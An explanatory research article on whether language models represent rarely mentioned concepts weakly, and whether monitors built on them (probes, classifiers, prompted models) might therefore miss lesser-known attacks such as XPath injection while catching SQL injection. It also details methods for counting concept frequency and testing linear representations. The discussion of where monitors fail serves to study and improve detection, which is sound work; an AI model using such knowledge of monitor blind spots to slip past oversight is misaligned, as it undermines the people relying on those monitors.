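# How well language models represent rare and frequent concepts, and what that means for detecting attacks

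## Frequency, internal representation and detection

Some concepts occur millions of times in the text a language model is first trained on, and others only a few dozen times. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside these models, have evidence that models tend to represent frequent concepts in a more orderly way. This matters for security because companies use language models, and small classifiers built on top of them, to detect attacks. A detector that relies on a model's internal representation of an attack could catch a well-known technique but miss an obscure one.

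In SQL injection, an attacker enters text into a website that becomes part of a command to the site's database, written in SQL, the query language many databases use. XPath injection does the same to data stored as nested, labelled text in the XML format. MITRE's *CWE-643*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, says XPath injection gives the attacker control over the structure of the query and notes that it is similar to SQL injection, differing mainly in its target.

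They are much less similar in fame. SQL injection came second in MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), and it is the stock example in discussions of web security, while XPath injection gets far less attention. (A ranking of weaknesses is only a stand-in for how often people write about them. The real gap for a given model depends on the text that went into it.)

A monitor is any system that reads a model's inputs, outputs, actions or internal numbers and raises an alert. Suppose a company gives its monitor one paragraph describing SQL injection and another describing XPath injection. The paragraphs are equal in length, detail and clarity, so the two attacks are description-matched. Will the monitor catch both?

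### From text to activations

Developers first pretrain a language model by adjusting its parameters so that it gets better at predicting the next token in a huge body of text. A token is a word or piece of a word. A common word is usually one token, while an unusual technical name may be split into several. Each prediction error changes the parameters slightly, so a concept that appears often has more chances to shape the model. A concept's pretraining frequency is the number of times it occurs in the pretraining text, counting all its names, and a rare concept is one with a low pretraining frequency.

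Word counts follow a power law known as Zipf's law. In its simplest form, the word at rank *r* occurs 1/*r* times as often as the most common word, so the word at rank 10,000 occurs one ten-thousandth as often. The gaps are large even among the most common words. *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (2025) reports that the counts of the first and third most frequent words in C4, a big collection of web text, differ by 2.3 billion. Concept counts tend to follow the same pattern, with a few very common concepts and a great many rare ones, even though one concept can have a dozen names and one name can cover several concepts.

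As a model processes a passage, each layer computes a vector for each token, often several thousand numbers long. This vector is the token's activation at that layer, and the activations contain the information the model has extracted from the passage so far. The simplest form this information could take is a linear representation, in which a single concept corresponds to a direction. The direction assigns a fixed weight to each number in the activation, and the weighted sum is high when the concept is present and low when it is absent.

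Models can also represent relations between things linearly. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) measured how well a linear map plus a constant, *Ws* + *b*, approximates a model's step from a subject to a related object, such as from Miles Davis to the trumpet. Here *s* is the activation for the subject, and the approximation is called a linear relational embedding (LRE). LRE quality correlated strongly (r = 0.82) with how often the subject and object occur together in the pretraining text, and good LREs formed consistently only above a threshold in the low thousands of co-occurrences.

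Why would frequency matter at all, if a model can simply give each concept its own direction? Because it runs out of room. An activation of 4,096 numbers has space for 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model deals in far more concepts than that. The usual explanation is superposition: the model stores more concepts than there are dimensions, so that their directions overlap and interfere. Suppose an activation *h* is a sum of concept directions, each of length one:

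*h* = *a*₁*v*₁ + *a*₂*v*₂ + *a*₃*v*₃ + …

Here *a*₁ is how strongly concept 1 is present. Estimating it with the product *v*₁·*h* gives *a*₁ + *a*₂(*v*₁·*v*₂) + *a*₃(*v*₁·*v*₃) + …, where every term after *a*₁ is noise. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√4096, or 0.016, so the noise is small as long as few concepts are active at once. One would expect training to favour frequent concepts and to represent rare ones more weakly or with more overlap, since mistakes about a rare concept add little to the total error.

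Researchers have two common tools for finding concepts in activations. A probe is a small classifier that they train on activations labelled, for example, as attack or no attack, while the language model stays fixed. The simplest probe learns a single direction. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that needs no labels and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Researchers then work out what a feature represents by looking at the passages that activate it.

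### Detectors and how to score them

Monitors depend on pretraining in different ways. A text classifier assigns a score to a message. Its builders often start with a small pretrained model and train it further on labelled attacks, so how often a concept appears in either dataset can affect the classifier. A prompted language model judges whether a request matches a written description of the attack. The description may make up for thin coverage in pretraining, which is the hope in the XPath case. A probe uses the monitored model's existing activations, so it needs almost no extra compute. An action monitor tracks the commands an AI agent runs, the files it opens and the network requests it sends. It can be any of the three types above and differs only in its input.

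To see how to grade any of these, imagine 10,000 requests, of which 100 are attacks.

| | Attack | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 80 | 99 | 179 |
| No alert | 20 | 9,801 | 9,821 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of real attacks that the detector flags, here 80 of 100, or 0.80. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless requests that it flags, 99 of 9,900, or 0.01. Precision is the share of alerts that are real attacks, 80 of 179, or 0.45. This detector wrongly flags only one harmless request in a hundred, but it still produces more false alerts than true ones because harmless requests far outnumber attacks.

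All of these figures depend on the threshold at which the detector raises an alert, but AUROC does not. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a random attack above a random harmless request, and 0.5 is chance. If two attacks score 0.9 and 0.4 and three harmless requests score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, the attack scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. AUROC is a convenient summary, but it can make a monitor look better than it is. In practice a monitor runs at one threshold, usually a strict one, and its recall there can be poor even when its AUROC is good.

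Recall can mislead when it is reported without a false-positive rate. In *How Code Representation Shapes False-Positive Dynamics in Cross-Language LLM Vulnerability Detection*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave samples of Java code to Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and asked whether each contained a flaw. On SQL injection, the model had near-perfect recall but a false-positive rate of 0.991, because it flagged nearly every sample. On insecure cookies, it had a recall of 0.083 and no false positives. Chen and colleagues suspect that the model reacts to surface patterns that pretraining has tied to certain flaws, strongly for some and weakly for others. They did not measure how often each flaw appears in pretraining text, so this is a guess. If it is right, heavy coverage of an attack in pretraining text may help a model detect it but also trigger alerts on code that merely resembles it.

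### Three links

The argument that a monitor will miss XPath injection because people write less about it has three links:

1. **Frequency to representation.** A model represents a concept more weakly when its pretraining frequency is low.
2. **Representation to detector.** The detector relies on that representation, so a weaker one gives it a weaker signal.
3. **Detector to missed attack.** The weaker signal leaves the attack below the alert threshold.

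The argument needs all of them, and each can fail while the others hold.

The correlation that Merullo and colleagues found supports a link between frequency and representation, but it concerns factual relations such as capitals and chief executives, and they say it is unclear whether common concepts have more linear representations or just ones that current methods find more easily. Other evidence points against the link. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) compared when models acquire a concept during pretraining with how often the terms in its name occur in the training data, and found no correlation across 1,270 fitted metrics. Models acquired some criteria far earlier than frequency predicts, and acquired others with everyday names, such as "active voice", late.

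There is also reason to doubt the link for XPath injection in particular, because the name may be rare but the concept combines the frequent ideas of untrusted input, a query and a database. A model that represents injection in general well might need very little text about XPath injection. The paragraph in the monitor's prompt could matter a great deal here, because it supplies the definition. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* also found that one family of models needs only a concept's name where another needs the definition.

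The second link can fail because a model may know a fact even when its linear representation of that fact is weak. In the training text of the largest OLMo model that Merullo and colleagues tested, which has 7 billion parameters, a star and its constellation occur together only about 21 times on average. The model still names the right constellation 84% of the time when its prompt includes five worked examples. Using the linear map to edit a star's activation makes the model name a different, chosen constellation only 44% of the time. How the model recalls these facts remains an open question. A prompted monitor can use the whole network, so it might work on a concept like this, where a linear probe could struggle.

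A detector may also not need the specific concept. In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) trained probes on one kind of conversation and tested them on other kinds. For spotting high-stakes situations, the median AUROC on the other kinds was 0.98 with synthetic training conversations and 0.87 with real ones, so those probes had learned something common to quite different high-stakes situations. For judging whether a reply followed the user's instruction, the medians were 0.80 with synthetic conversations and 0.59 with real ones, the latter not far above chance. So a detector can use general signs for some targets but mostly not for others. Injection attacks plausibly share such signs, since they all put commands where data belongs. But Checkervarty did not test attack techniques, and a probe for "harmful" might respond to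 something else.

Whether a weaker signal leads to a missed attack depends partly on the alert threshold. If SQL injection scores 0.9 and XPath injection 0.7, a monitor that alerts at 0.5 catches both, but one that alerts at 0.8 misses XPath injection. A weak signal can also lead to false alarms instead of misses. In *ABSENTIA*, Duarte, Oke and colleagues (2026) tested one tool on the flaws behind both attacks, using cases from a synthetic Python benchmark. The tool uses language-model agents to search a web application's source code for weaknesses.

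| Model inside the tool | Flaw | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-2.5 | SQL injection | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| MiniMax-2.5 | XPath injection | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Claude Sonnet-5 | SQL injection | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Claude Sonnet-5 | XPath injection | 1.00 | 0.10 |

MiniMax-2.5 separated vulnerable code from safe code better for SQL injection, the more famous flaw, than for XPath injection. Its recall minus its false-positive rate was 0.60 for SQL injection and 0.40 for XPath injection. Recall alone was higher for XPath injection, where the model found every vulnerable case but also flagged 60% of the safe ones. With the stronger model, the gap was smaller, at 1.00 against 0.90. These results don't isolate the effect of fame, because the benchmark doesn't make the two sets of cases equally hard. The tool also audits only code, not live traffic.

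### What "rare" can mean

*Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (2025) reports that language models do significantly worse on "Rare" types of software flaw than on "Common" ones. The "Rare" group consists of types that seldom occur in real software, plus one type that involves the handling of unusual conditions. Neither criterion measures how often a flaw type appears in pretraining text, so the result is not direct evidence that this frequency affects detection. In this field, "rare" can mean at least three things, namely seldom found in real software, involving unusual conditions, or seldom mentioned in pretraining text, and an attack can have any one of these properties without the others.

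A *lesser-known attack* is a technique with low pretraining frequency, meaning that it appears rarely in the text used to pretrain the language model. Pretraining frequency is the property that matters for the first link, and it doesn't depend on what the detector's builders do later.

An *unseen attack* is of a kind absent from the detector's own training examples. Even SQL injection would be unseen for a detector trained only on phishing messages. Training sets also commonly contain only a few examples of a given kind. *A Systematic Literature Review on Detecting Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (2025) notes that one dataset, CVEfixes, covers 272 types of flaw but has few examples of most of them. This scarcity can severely weaken a detector. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Multi-Language Software Vulnerability Detection* (2025), the model CodeQwen1.5, after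 further training on labelled JavaScript code, found no vulnerable functions for 30 types of flaw. Of those types, 21 each made up less than 1% of the vulnerable functions in that training set. This is strong evidence that having few labelled examples hurts detection, but it doesn't show whether pretraining frequency also contributed to the failures, because well-known flaws may also have had more labelled examples.

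An *infrequent attack* makes up a small share of the traffic that a detector sees, however well known it is. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes a list of the main security risks for web applications, describes SQL injection in its 2025 edition as "low frequency/high impact". That description concerns flaws found in applications rather than attacks in traffic, but it shows that a well-known weakness can be infrequent. When attacks are less frequent, a detector's precision falls even if its recall and false-positive rate stay the same. If the number of attacks in the table of 10,000 requests drops from 100 to 10, the same detector, with a recall of 0.80 and a false-positive rate of 0.01, raises 8 true alerts and about 100 false ones, and its precision drops from 0.45 to about 0.07.

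Overall recall can also hide a detector's failure on a rare attack. If 95 of the original 100 attacks were SQL injections and 5 were XPath injections, a detector could miss all 5 and still have a recall of 0.80, provided it caught 80 of the 95. The failure is visible only if someone computes recall separately for each type of attack. Even then, low recall on XPath injection would not show that the cause was its rarity in the pretraining data, since the detector might have had fewer examples of it to learn from. A matched test would have to give both attacks equally good descriptions, equal numbers of training examples and test cases of equal difficulty, so that pretraining frequency is the main difference left.

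## Estimating how often a model has seen a concept

The first step in the argument links how often a concept appears in a model's training text to how well the model represents it, so testing that step requires an estimate of the concept's frequency. To get one, a researcher lists every name for the concept, decides what counts as one occurrence, and searches the training text. If the developer has not released that text, the researcher has to use a substitute and estimate how far off it might be. The errors can exceed a factor of a hundred, enough to make a famous concept look rare.

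### Names and units

Most concepts have several names. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) counted mentions of countries in the training text of OLMo-2, a family of models from the research institute Ai2, which publishes the text it trains on. They combined "U.S.A.", "United States" and "the U.S." into one count. The totals were large even for small countries, with 6.8 million mentions of Luxembourg compared with 441 million of China.

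The next choice is whether to count mentions or documents. A tutorial that uses the phrase "SQL injection" 40 times adds 40 to the mention count but only one to the document count. Pretraining frequency is measured in mentions, but a document count is also useful because one repetitive page can't inflate it.

The third common unit is co-occurrence, the number of passages that contain two terms together. It suits facts, since a passage with both "France" and "Paris" quite often includes something about the capital, but it suits looser ideas less well. Merullo and colleagues give the example of "researching history" and "historian", where a writer can explain what a historian is without using the first phrase. Attack techniques are closer to this second case, since someone can describe XPath injection in full without using its name alongside any particular second term.

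### Counting in the training text

Developers train a model on sequences of text of a fixed length, grouped into batches, and a long document usually spans several sequences. Batch Search, a tool that Merullo and colleagues released, searches the batches used in training and records every place where a term appears. It counts two terms as co-occurring if they appear in the same sequence. The group's search for about 10,000 terms in Dolma, the corpus of roughly 2 trillion tokens behind the earlier OLMo models, took about a day on 900 processors. Because the batches have an order, the tool can also give counts up to any point in training. Chan and colleagues used these counts to compare each partly trained version of a model with what it had seen so far.

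WIMBD, short for "What's in My Big Data?", is an index of whole documents in Dolma and several other corpora. Using it requires no record of the training batches, but it overcounts co-occurrences because it counts terms that appear anywhere in the same document. For example, if a 10,000-token security guide mentions SQL injection on its first page and XPath injection on its last, WIMBD counts a co-occurrence. But if the training sequences are 4,000 tokens long, the model never processes those two mentions together.

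The choice between the two counts made little difference for the factual pairs that Merullo and colleagues studied. The counts correlated at 0.99, and the best-fit line had a slope of 0.94, so for every 100 co-occurrences in WIMBD there were roughly 94 in the batches. They used WIMBD for GPT-J, an older open model whose batches they could not reconstruct. The gap could be wider for security catalogues, which list hundreds of unrelated weaknesses in one long document.

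Some developers pack several short documents into one sequence, and Batch Search will then count a pair of terms that come from two unrelated documents. The model did process both terms together, but the count isn't evidence that any text connects them. Batch Search does handle repetition correctly, because text that a developer trains on twice appears twice in the batches but only once in a document index.

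Search speed limits how many concepts can be counted in a large corpus. He, He and colleagues (2025), in *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?*, wanted to count how often millions of people, places and things appear in Dolma, an 11-terabyte corpus. A plain scan for 100 of them took 20 hours. They built an FM-index, a compressed index in which search time depends on the length of the phrase and hardly at all on the size of the corpus. The same search then took 20 minutes. They found that about two-thirds of the entities with English names occur fewer than 1,000 times, and only about 5% occur more than 100,000 times.

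### When the string is not the concept

All of these tools match strings of text, so they can miss mentions of a concept or count text about something else. For example, the Buffalo Bills, an American football team, are also called "Buffalo", "the Bills" and "the team". Searching for the full name misses those mentions, and searching for "Buffalo" finds only some of them, plus text about the city and the animal.

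Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, avoided this by labelling the text with the entity each phrase refers to. They worked on the whole of English Wikipedia, 3.6 billion tokens, and gave each mention an identifier from Wikidata, a public database of facts in which the team and the city have separate entries. The identifiers came from three places:

- **Hyperlinks.** Wikipedia's editors have already linked many names to the right article. This gave 115 million mentions.
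- **Entity linking.** A model compares the words around a name with short descriptions of the candidates and picks the best match. This gave 203 million.
- **Coreference resolution.** Another model groups phrases that refer to the same thing, such as "the team", "their" and "the Bills". If a hyperlink or the linking model has identified one phrase in the group, the rest take the same identifier. This gave 310 million.

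The three overlap, and the total is about 400 million mentions of more than 7 million entities.

To test the labels, the group retrieved passages for 1,000 entities and had a language model judge whether each passage really mentioned the entity. Retrieval by identifier found more correct passages than string search for 66% to 80% of the entities, depending on the type of string search. Its precision also stayed at or above 97% as the group retrieved more passages per entity. Precision fell to 84% for a case-sensitive search for the standard name, and to 27% for a case-insensitive search that included every alias.

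That last figure is a problem for anyone who sums counts over aliases, as both He and Chan did. The problem is probably mild for countries, since few other things are called "United States". It could be serious for millions of assorted entities, and Gottesman and colleagues found that adding aliases did more harm than good overall.

Labelling a model's full training corpus would take too long. Labelling Wikipedia, which makes up about 0.09% of OLMo-2's training tokens, took eight high-end graphics processors five days. At that rate, the full corpus would take the same processors about 15 years. He et al. considered running a name-recognition model over Dolma but decided against it because the fast models were imprecise and the accurate ones were too slow. The practical compromise is to count strings, read a random sample of the matches for each string, and scale the count by the share that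 are correct.

### Proxies for closed training data

Researchers don't have the training data for most commercial models, so they need a proxy to estimate how often a concept appears in it. Two published checks of such proxies gave very different results.

In *The Rise of Parameter Specialization for Knowledge Storage in Large Language Models*, Hong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used Wikipedia page views from 2010 to 2019 to estimate how common a concept is. For 525 concepts, page views had a Spearman correlation of 0.814 with counts in the Pile, an open collection of about 800 gigabytes of text. (Spearman's measure compares two rankings, and 1 means the order is identical.) A study by He and colleagues compared the number of Wikidata facts that involve an entity with the entity's count in Dolma, another text collection. On a logarithmic scale, the Pearson correlation, which measures how well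 a straight line fits, was only 0.291.

The choice of statistic doesn't explain the gap, because the second study's Spearman correlation was even lower, at 0.255. The proxies differ in that page views reflect what people want to read about, while a count of Wikidata facts reflects what volunteers and their scripts have entered. A script can enter thousands of villages that hardly anyone writes about.

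The two studies also chose their concepts differently. Hong and colleagues started from 2,400 random Wikipedia pages and removed, by hand, ambiguous titles such as "Apple", very abstract ones, and any page under 1,000 words. That left concepts that a string search can count fairly well. The study by He and colleagues used every entity in a subset of Wikidata with a usable English name, including ambiguous ones. Some of the weak correlation may therefore come from inaccurate string counts in Dolma rather than from Wikidata. The studies also used different corpora, and neither tested the other's proxy on its own concepts, so the correlations of 0.814 and 0.291 don't show that page views are nearly three times as good a proxy.

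Even with the better figure, errors on single concepts can still be large. The three most viewed concepts in the first study were Wikipedia, Barack Obama and India, in that order. Their counts in the Pile are in the reverse order, at about 0.91 million, 0.98 million and 3.84 million.

At the bottom of the list is "Dark Souls (video game)", with a count of 49. This is hard to believe for a game that sold millions of copies. The likely explanation is the parenthesis. Wikipedia adds "(video game)" to tell the article apart from others with a similar title, but people writing about the game just call it Dark Souls, so a search for the full title would find little besides copies of Wikipedia and lists of its articles. Hong and colleagues don't give their exact search string, so this remains an inference, though a search for "Dark Souls" alone would soon settle it. (That search would overcount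 in turn, since it also matches the sequels.)

The page-view figure for the same entry is 27, compared with about a million for India, and looks just as wrong. It may also count only views under the exact title and miss readers who arrived under another one. If so, both figures are wrong in the same direction, and the entry raises the correlation instead of lowering it as it should.

Merullo and colleagues estimated frequency from the model itself. They trained a regression on OLMo, where they knew the true counts, using measurements of how linearly the model represents a fact and its confidence in the answer. They then applied the regression to GPT-J. For the object of a fact, 65% of the estimates were within a factor of ten of the true count, compared with 31% for always guessing the average. When they trained on GPT-J and applied the regression to OLMo, the figures were 49% and 41%. Individual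 estimates could be far off. Princess Diana occurs 27,094 times, but the regression estimated 5,826 from the fact that she is Prince William's mother and 131 from the fact that she is Prince Harry's.

However accurate this method becomes, it can't be used to test the first link, whether a concept's frequency predicts how well a model represents it. The method infers frequency from the quality of the representation, so the test would be circular.

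When a model's training corpus is open, it is better to count how often a concept appears in it than to rely on page views. Gottesman and colleagues compared several measures on factual questions and found that the number of passages containing both the subject and the answer tracked their model's accuracy more closely than page views did.

### Mentions and depth of explanation

Counting mentions gives each one the same weight, regardless of how much the document explains. One document might name XPath injection once in a list of 200 weaknesses, while another might spend ten pages on how it works, with queries and fixes. A model probably learns more about a technique mentioned 300 times in a handful of thorough tutorials than about one mentioned 500 times only in lists, even though the latter has a higher pretraining frequency.

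Some evidence suggests that the kind of mention matters. Gottesman and colleagues looked at facts whose subject and answer appear together in more than 1,000 passages, and split them by whether their model answered correctly. For the facts it got right, a larger share of the training steps containing the pair had both the subject and the answer named explicitly, instead of referred to by a pronoun or a description. The rarest facts showed no such difference. This is a correlation, and it concerns how a text refers to a thing, not how well it explains it. Merullo and colleagues speculate that the way a text presents a fact has minimal effect on whether a linear representation forms. They did not test this, but it could be tested with Batch Search, which records the position of every match.

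To roughly measure depth as well as frequency, one can easily record how many documents use the name at least five times or have it in a heading, and how many words those documents contain. Depth and frequency will often rise together, because people write more tutorials about famous attacks. The few techniques that are high in one and low in the other are therefore especially useful for telling which of the two affects a model.

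### A counting plan for the two injection attacks

The studies above report counts for countries, people and video games, not for attack techniques, so what follows is a plan without results. It starts with the names:

| Search string | Counts towards | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "SQL injection" | SQL injection | Also occurs inside "blind SQL injection"; searching for both counts one mention twice |
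| "SQLi" | SQL injection | "SQLite" and "mysqli", two common pieces of database software, contain the same letters |
| "CWE-89" | SQL injection | Also the start of longer identifiers such as CWE-890 |
| "XPath injection" | XPath injection | Misses wordings such as "inject code into an XPath query" |
| "CWE-643" | XPath injection | Probably occurs mostly in lists and database records, with little explanation |
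| "XML injection" | Neither | Names a broader weakness |

MITRE's catalogue entry for XPath injection is titled "Improper Neutralization of Data within XPath Expressions ('XPath Injection')". Hardly anyone writes that out, so counting occurrences of the full title would underestimate how often a model has seen the concept.

Most of these mistakes inflate the count for SQL injection or shrink the count for XPath injection, so a careless search would exaggerate how much more often SQL injection appears. The worst mistake is in the "SQLi" row, and a case-sensitive, whole-word search removes most of the problem.

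The next step is to pick a model with open training text, such as one of the OLMo models, and run Batch Search on its batches. Since Batch Search matches tokens, the list needs each variant in capitals and lower case, which may split into different tokens. For each string *i*, the researcher then reads about 100 random matches and notes the share *p*ᵢ that are really about the attack. With *c*ᵢ as the raw count, the estimate is

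*N* = *p*₁*c*₁ + *p*₂*c*₂ + *p*₃*c*₃ + …

after removing double counts. This corrects for false matches but not for missed mentions. To estimate those, the researcher can sample sequences that contain "XPath" near words like "attacker" or "untrusted input" but none of the listed names, and see how many describe the attack. The same check for SQL injection keeps the comparison fair. The document counts and the measure of depth go alongside *N*.

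For a closed model, the best substitute is probably the same count in an open corpus. He and colleagues offer some support for this. For most of the relations they tested, Dolma counts also predicted which way round Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 recognise a fact better, even though those models' training data is undisclosed. Page views would be a second choice, because a specialised technique may not have its own article.

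These estimates don't have to be exact. The argument about missed attacks depends on SQL injection being far more frequent than XPath injection, and an error of 6% or even a factor of two would not change that. If SQL injection is still more than ten times as frequent after the least favourable corrections, the two attacks differ enough in frequency to serve as the famous and the lesser-known case in a test.

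## Testing whether a factual relation is represented linearly

Merullo and colleagues compared how often a model has seen a concept with how well the model represents it, using linear relational embeddings (LREs), which are linear maps from a subject to a related object. *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2023) had developed the method for language models and tested it on 47 relations, from countries and their capitals to verbs and their past tenses. For about half of these, the map reproduced most of the model's answers. For some of the others, the model could clearly recall the facts, but none of the linear maps tested could reproduce them. Merullo and colleagues wanted to know why linear maps worked for the first group and not the second.

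### Deriving the linear map

Given the prompt "Miles Davis plays the", the open model GPT-J continues with "trumpet". As it processes the name, its early layers build up an activation that contains much of what the model has learned about Miles Davis. Call this activation *s*, taken at the last token of the name in one of the middle layers, and call the final-layer activation at the end of the prompt *o*. The model's last step, the decoder, turns *o* into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and "trumpet" comes out on top. Everything between the two activations is some function *F* of *s* and the surrounding text *c*:

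*o* = *F*(*s*, *c*)

*F* covers many layers and is far from linear overall. But a smooth curve looks straight from close enough, and the same goes for *F* near any one subject. Take a reference subject with activation *s*ᵢ, say the tuba player Carol Jantsch. The first-order Taylor approximation around her is

*F*(*s*, *c*) ≈ *F*(*s*ᵢ, *c*) + *J*ᵢ(*s* − *s*ᵢ)

Here *J*ᵢ is the Jacobian, a table of slopes. For each number in the input and each number in the output, it gives how fast the output number changes with the input number. GPT-J's activations have 4,096 numbers, so the table has almost 17 million entries. Multiplying out the bracket and collecting everything that doesn't depend on *s* gives

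*F*(*s*, *c*) ≈ *J*ᵢ*s* + *r*ᵢ, where *r*ᵢ = *F*(*s*ᵢ, *c*) − *J*ᵢ*s*ᵢ

This is already a linear map plus a constant, but it suits only subjects whose activations resemble Carol Jantsch's. The method therefore repeats the calculation for eight reference subjects and averages the results:

*W* = (*J*₁ + … + *J*₈)/8 and *b* = (*r*₁ + … + *r*₈)/8

To simplify the arithmetic, suppose an activation is a single number, *F*(*s*) = *s*²/4 + 4, and the reference subjects are at 2 and 4. At those points *F* equals 5 and 8, with slopes of 1 and 2, so the remainders are 5 − 1×2 = 3 and 8 − 2×4 = 0. Averaging the slopes gives *W* = 1.5, and averaging the remainders gives *b* = 1.5. For a new subject at 3, the line gives 1.5×3 + 1.5 = 6, and the true value is 6.25.

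The approximation was good there because the two slopes were fairly similar. Likewise, an LRE works only if the eight Jacobians roughly agree, meaning the model gets from musician to instrument in much the same way for every musician. The map comes directly from the model's slopes and, unlike a probe, isn't trained to give correct answers.

One correction remains. When Hernandez and colleagues compared *W* with how much the output really changes from one subject to another, *W* was too shallow, by a factor of about 2.5 for athletes' sports and more than 4 for capital cities. Part of the trouble is that models repeatedly rescale their activations to a standard size, so a local slope gives the direction of a change better than its magnitude. They therefore multiply *W* by a number β:

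LRE(*s*) = β*Ws* + *b*

If β is too small, the constant *b* dominates and the map gives nearly the same answer for every subject. In GPT-J, the map reproduced an average of 43% of the model's answers with β = 1 and 59% with β = 2.25. Hernandez and colleagues chose one β per model, while Merullo and colleagues chose one per relation so that no relation would score badly just because a shared β didn't suit it.

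### Faithfulness and causality

Faithfulness, one of two scores for an LRE, is the share of subjects for which the map and the full model produce the same top token. For Miles Davis, a researcher computes β*Ws* + *b*, passes the result to the decoder and checks whether "trumpet" is the top token. The map is compared with the model's own answer rather than the correct one, so if GPT-J wrongly predicted "piano", a faithful map would have to predict "piano" too.

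This score is useless when a model gives the same answer to everything, because a map with *W* = 0 and a suitable constant would then be perfectly faithful. Models often do this early in training. Answers that share a first token cause a similar problem, since the score looks only at that token. In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) at first measured a perfect 1.00 for the birth years and election years of presidents, because both the model and the map were producing only the space before the year. When they moved the space into the prompt, the scores dropped to 0.74 and 0.79. When asked where people studied, their model answered "University" for 54 of 91 people, which is little evidence of whether it could name the right place.

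Causality runs the map backwards. Let *s*′ be the activation for the singer Cat Stevens, from which the model gets to *o*′ and the answer "guitar". If the map is right, then (leaving β aside) *o*′ − *o* = *W*(*s*′ − *s*), so the change that would turn Miles Davis into a guitarist is

Δ*s* = *W*⁻¹(*o*′ − *o*)

The researcher adds Δ*s* to the activation for Miles Davis without changing the prompt, then lets the model continue the text. GPT-J continued the prompt with "trumpet in his band" before the edit and "guitar live with his band" after it. Hernandez and colleagues count this edit as a success because "guitar" is now the top prediction. Causality is the share of edits that succeed.

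Inverting *W* can amplify noise. If *W* shrinks a direction to a thousandth of its size, the inverse magnifies that direction, and any noise in it, a thousandfold. Hernandez and colleagues therefore invert only the strongest directions of *W*. In one of their sweeps, keeping more directions improved the edits up to about 256 directions, then made them worse.

Causality gives better evidence than faithfulness that the model uses the direction, because it measures whether changing the activation changes the answer. It is also easier to score well on. In GPT-J, causality averaged 0.81 across relations and faithfulness averaged 0.59, so a rough map can still be good enough to change the model's answer. Merullo and colleagues prefer causality because faithfulness is misleading for early versions of a model. Their main causality score is less strict, and they treat the strict score, which requires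 the new answer to rank first, as a separate measure.

### Co-occurrence and the thresholds

Merullo and colleagues used 25 factual relations from the earlier collection, such as a company's headquarters, a person's mother and a country's currency, with 10,488 distinct subjects and objects. They dropped the relation between landmarks and continents because 74% of the answers were Antarctica. They studied OLMo-1B, OLMo-7B and GPT-J. For the two OLMo models they tested eight versions, saved at points between 41 billion and about 2 trillion tokens of training. They used Batch Search to count how often each subject and object had occurred together up to each point.

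Hernandez and colleagues required the model to answer all eight reference facts correctly. Merullo and colleagues did not, because an early version of a model gets many facts wrong and would have needed a different set of eight. Whether the reference answers were right or wrong did not notably affect the scores, presumably because the slopes describe how a model uses a subject even when it produces the wrong object.

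Causality correlated with co-occurrence at *r* = 0.82. The correlation was 0.66 with the count of the subject alone and 0.59 with the count of the object alone. Squaring 0.82 gives 0.67, so co-occurrence accounts for about two-thirds of the variation in causality and leaves a third to something else. Above a certain average count, mean causality exceeded 0.9, which Merullo and colleagues call nearly perfectly linear:

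| Model | Parameters | Average co-occurrences per pair |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | 7 billion | about 1,000 |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | about 2,000 |
| OLMo-1B | 1 billion | about 4,000 |

The smallest of the three models needed the most exposure to form linear representations. Larger models may therefore need fewer examples, but three models are too few to establish this.

Judging by the saved versions, relations whose pairs had passed the threshold in the first 41 billion tokens, about 2% of the total, very likely had good LREs by then. This helps to rule out the possibility that good LREs appear late in training, once a model has improved at everything, regardless of the counts. Linear structure can even come before correct answers. At one stage, causality for the relation between foods and their countries was 65%, while the model answered only 42% of the questions correctly, even with five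 worked examples in the prompt. By the end of training, the two figures differed by 11% on average across relations.

Comparing the number of mentions of XPath injection with the threshold of 1,000 would not show whether a model represents the concept well. The threshold applies to an average over all the pairs in a relation, so a relation that passes it can include many rare pairs, and the map fitted to the relation may or may not work for them. The threshold is also closer to a sufficient condition than a necessary one. The paper's conclusion says that relations below it will not have LREs, but the abstract says that good LREs form consistently, "but not exclusively", above it.

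The correlation is also weaker outside factual relations. It was 0.42 for eight commonsense relations, such as the one between a fruit and the colour of its skin, though co-occurrence may also be a worse measure of exposure for these. A concept such as "this input is an attack" is even less like a relation between two names, and the study did not test any harmful concepts.

### What else could explain the correlation

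Merullo and colleagues did not vary the frequencies themselves, because pretraining a model again with more or fewer mentions of particular facts costs too much. They make no causal claim. Relations that people write about often also differ from other relations in ways that could affect an LRE.

The number of possible answers is one such difference. There are seven continents, but nearly every company has its own chief executive. In Rohweder and colleagues' tests on OLMo-3-7B, a later OLMo model, faithfulness was 0.92 for landmarks and their continents and 0.05 for companies and their chief executives. A map can do well on continents by narrowing down a short list, without using much information about the particular landmark. Short lists also tend to consist of frequently mentioned things, so list length could explain some of the apparent effect of frequency.

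Rohweder and colleagues also correlated LRE quality with frequency across 28 relations, which makes their study a partial replication:

| Frequency measure | Merullo and colleagues, causality | Rohweder and colleagues, faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Subject and object together | 0.82 | 0.46 |
| Subject alone | 0.66 | 0.14 |
| Object alone | 0.59 | 0.57 |

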